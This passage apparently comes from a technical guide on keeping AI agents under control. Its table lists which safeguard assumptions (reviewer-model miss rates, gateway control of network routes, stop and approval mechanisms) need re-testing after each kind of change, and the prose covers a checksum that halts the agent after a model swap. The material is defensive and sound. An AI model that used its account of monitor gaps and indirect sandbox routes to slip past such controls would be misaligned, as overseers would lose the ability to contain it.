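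| Update to the harness or framework | Pausing and cancelling work | Tests of every approval and stop, including actions that run in parallel |
| New version of the reviewer model, or new instructions for it | The measured miss rate | The full set of dangerous and harmless actions, and the overlap with any other monitor |
| Change to the network or a shared service | The gateway controls every route out | Connection tests from inside the sandbox, and a new search for indirect routes |
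| New kind of work, such as another programming language | The test cases resemble real use | Reviewer tests on examples of that work |
| An incident, a near miss or a newly published flaw in a safeguard | The safeguards work as the company believed | The test that should have revealed the problem, once someone has written it |

ISO's rule for validated subsystems helps with the deterministic safeguards. If a supplier has tested its gateway thoroughly, the company can concentrate on testing its own settings. The rule helps less with a reviewer model, since a miss rate measured on another company's agents may not hold for this company's agents.

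Switching to a new model is the most demanding change, because it can undermine safeguards that nobody has touched. It is also the change developers are most likely to make casually, since it may take only one line in a settings file. The checksum would detect that edit and keep the agent stopped until someone had run the tests. Most of the tests could run overnight without staff, but the adversarial test takes people several days, so the company might reasonably skip some model releases and keep using a version it has already tested.
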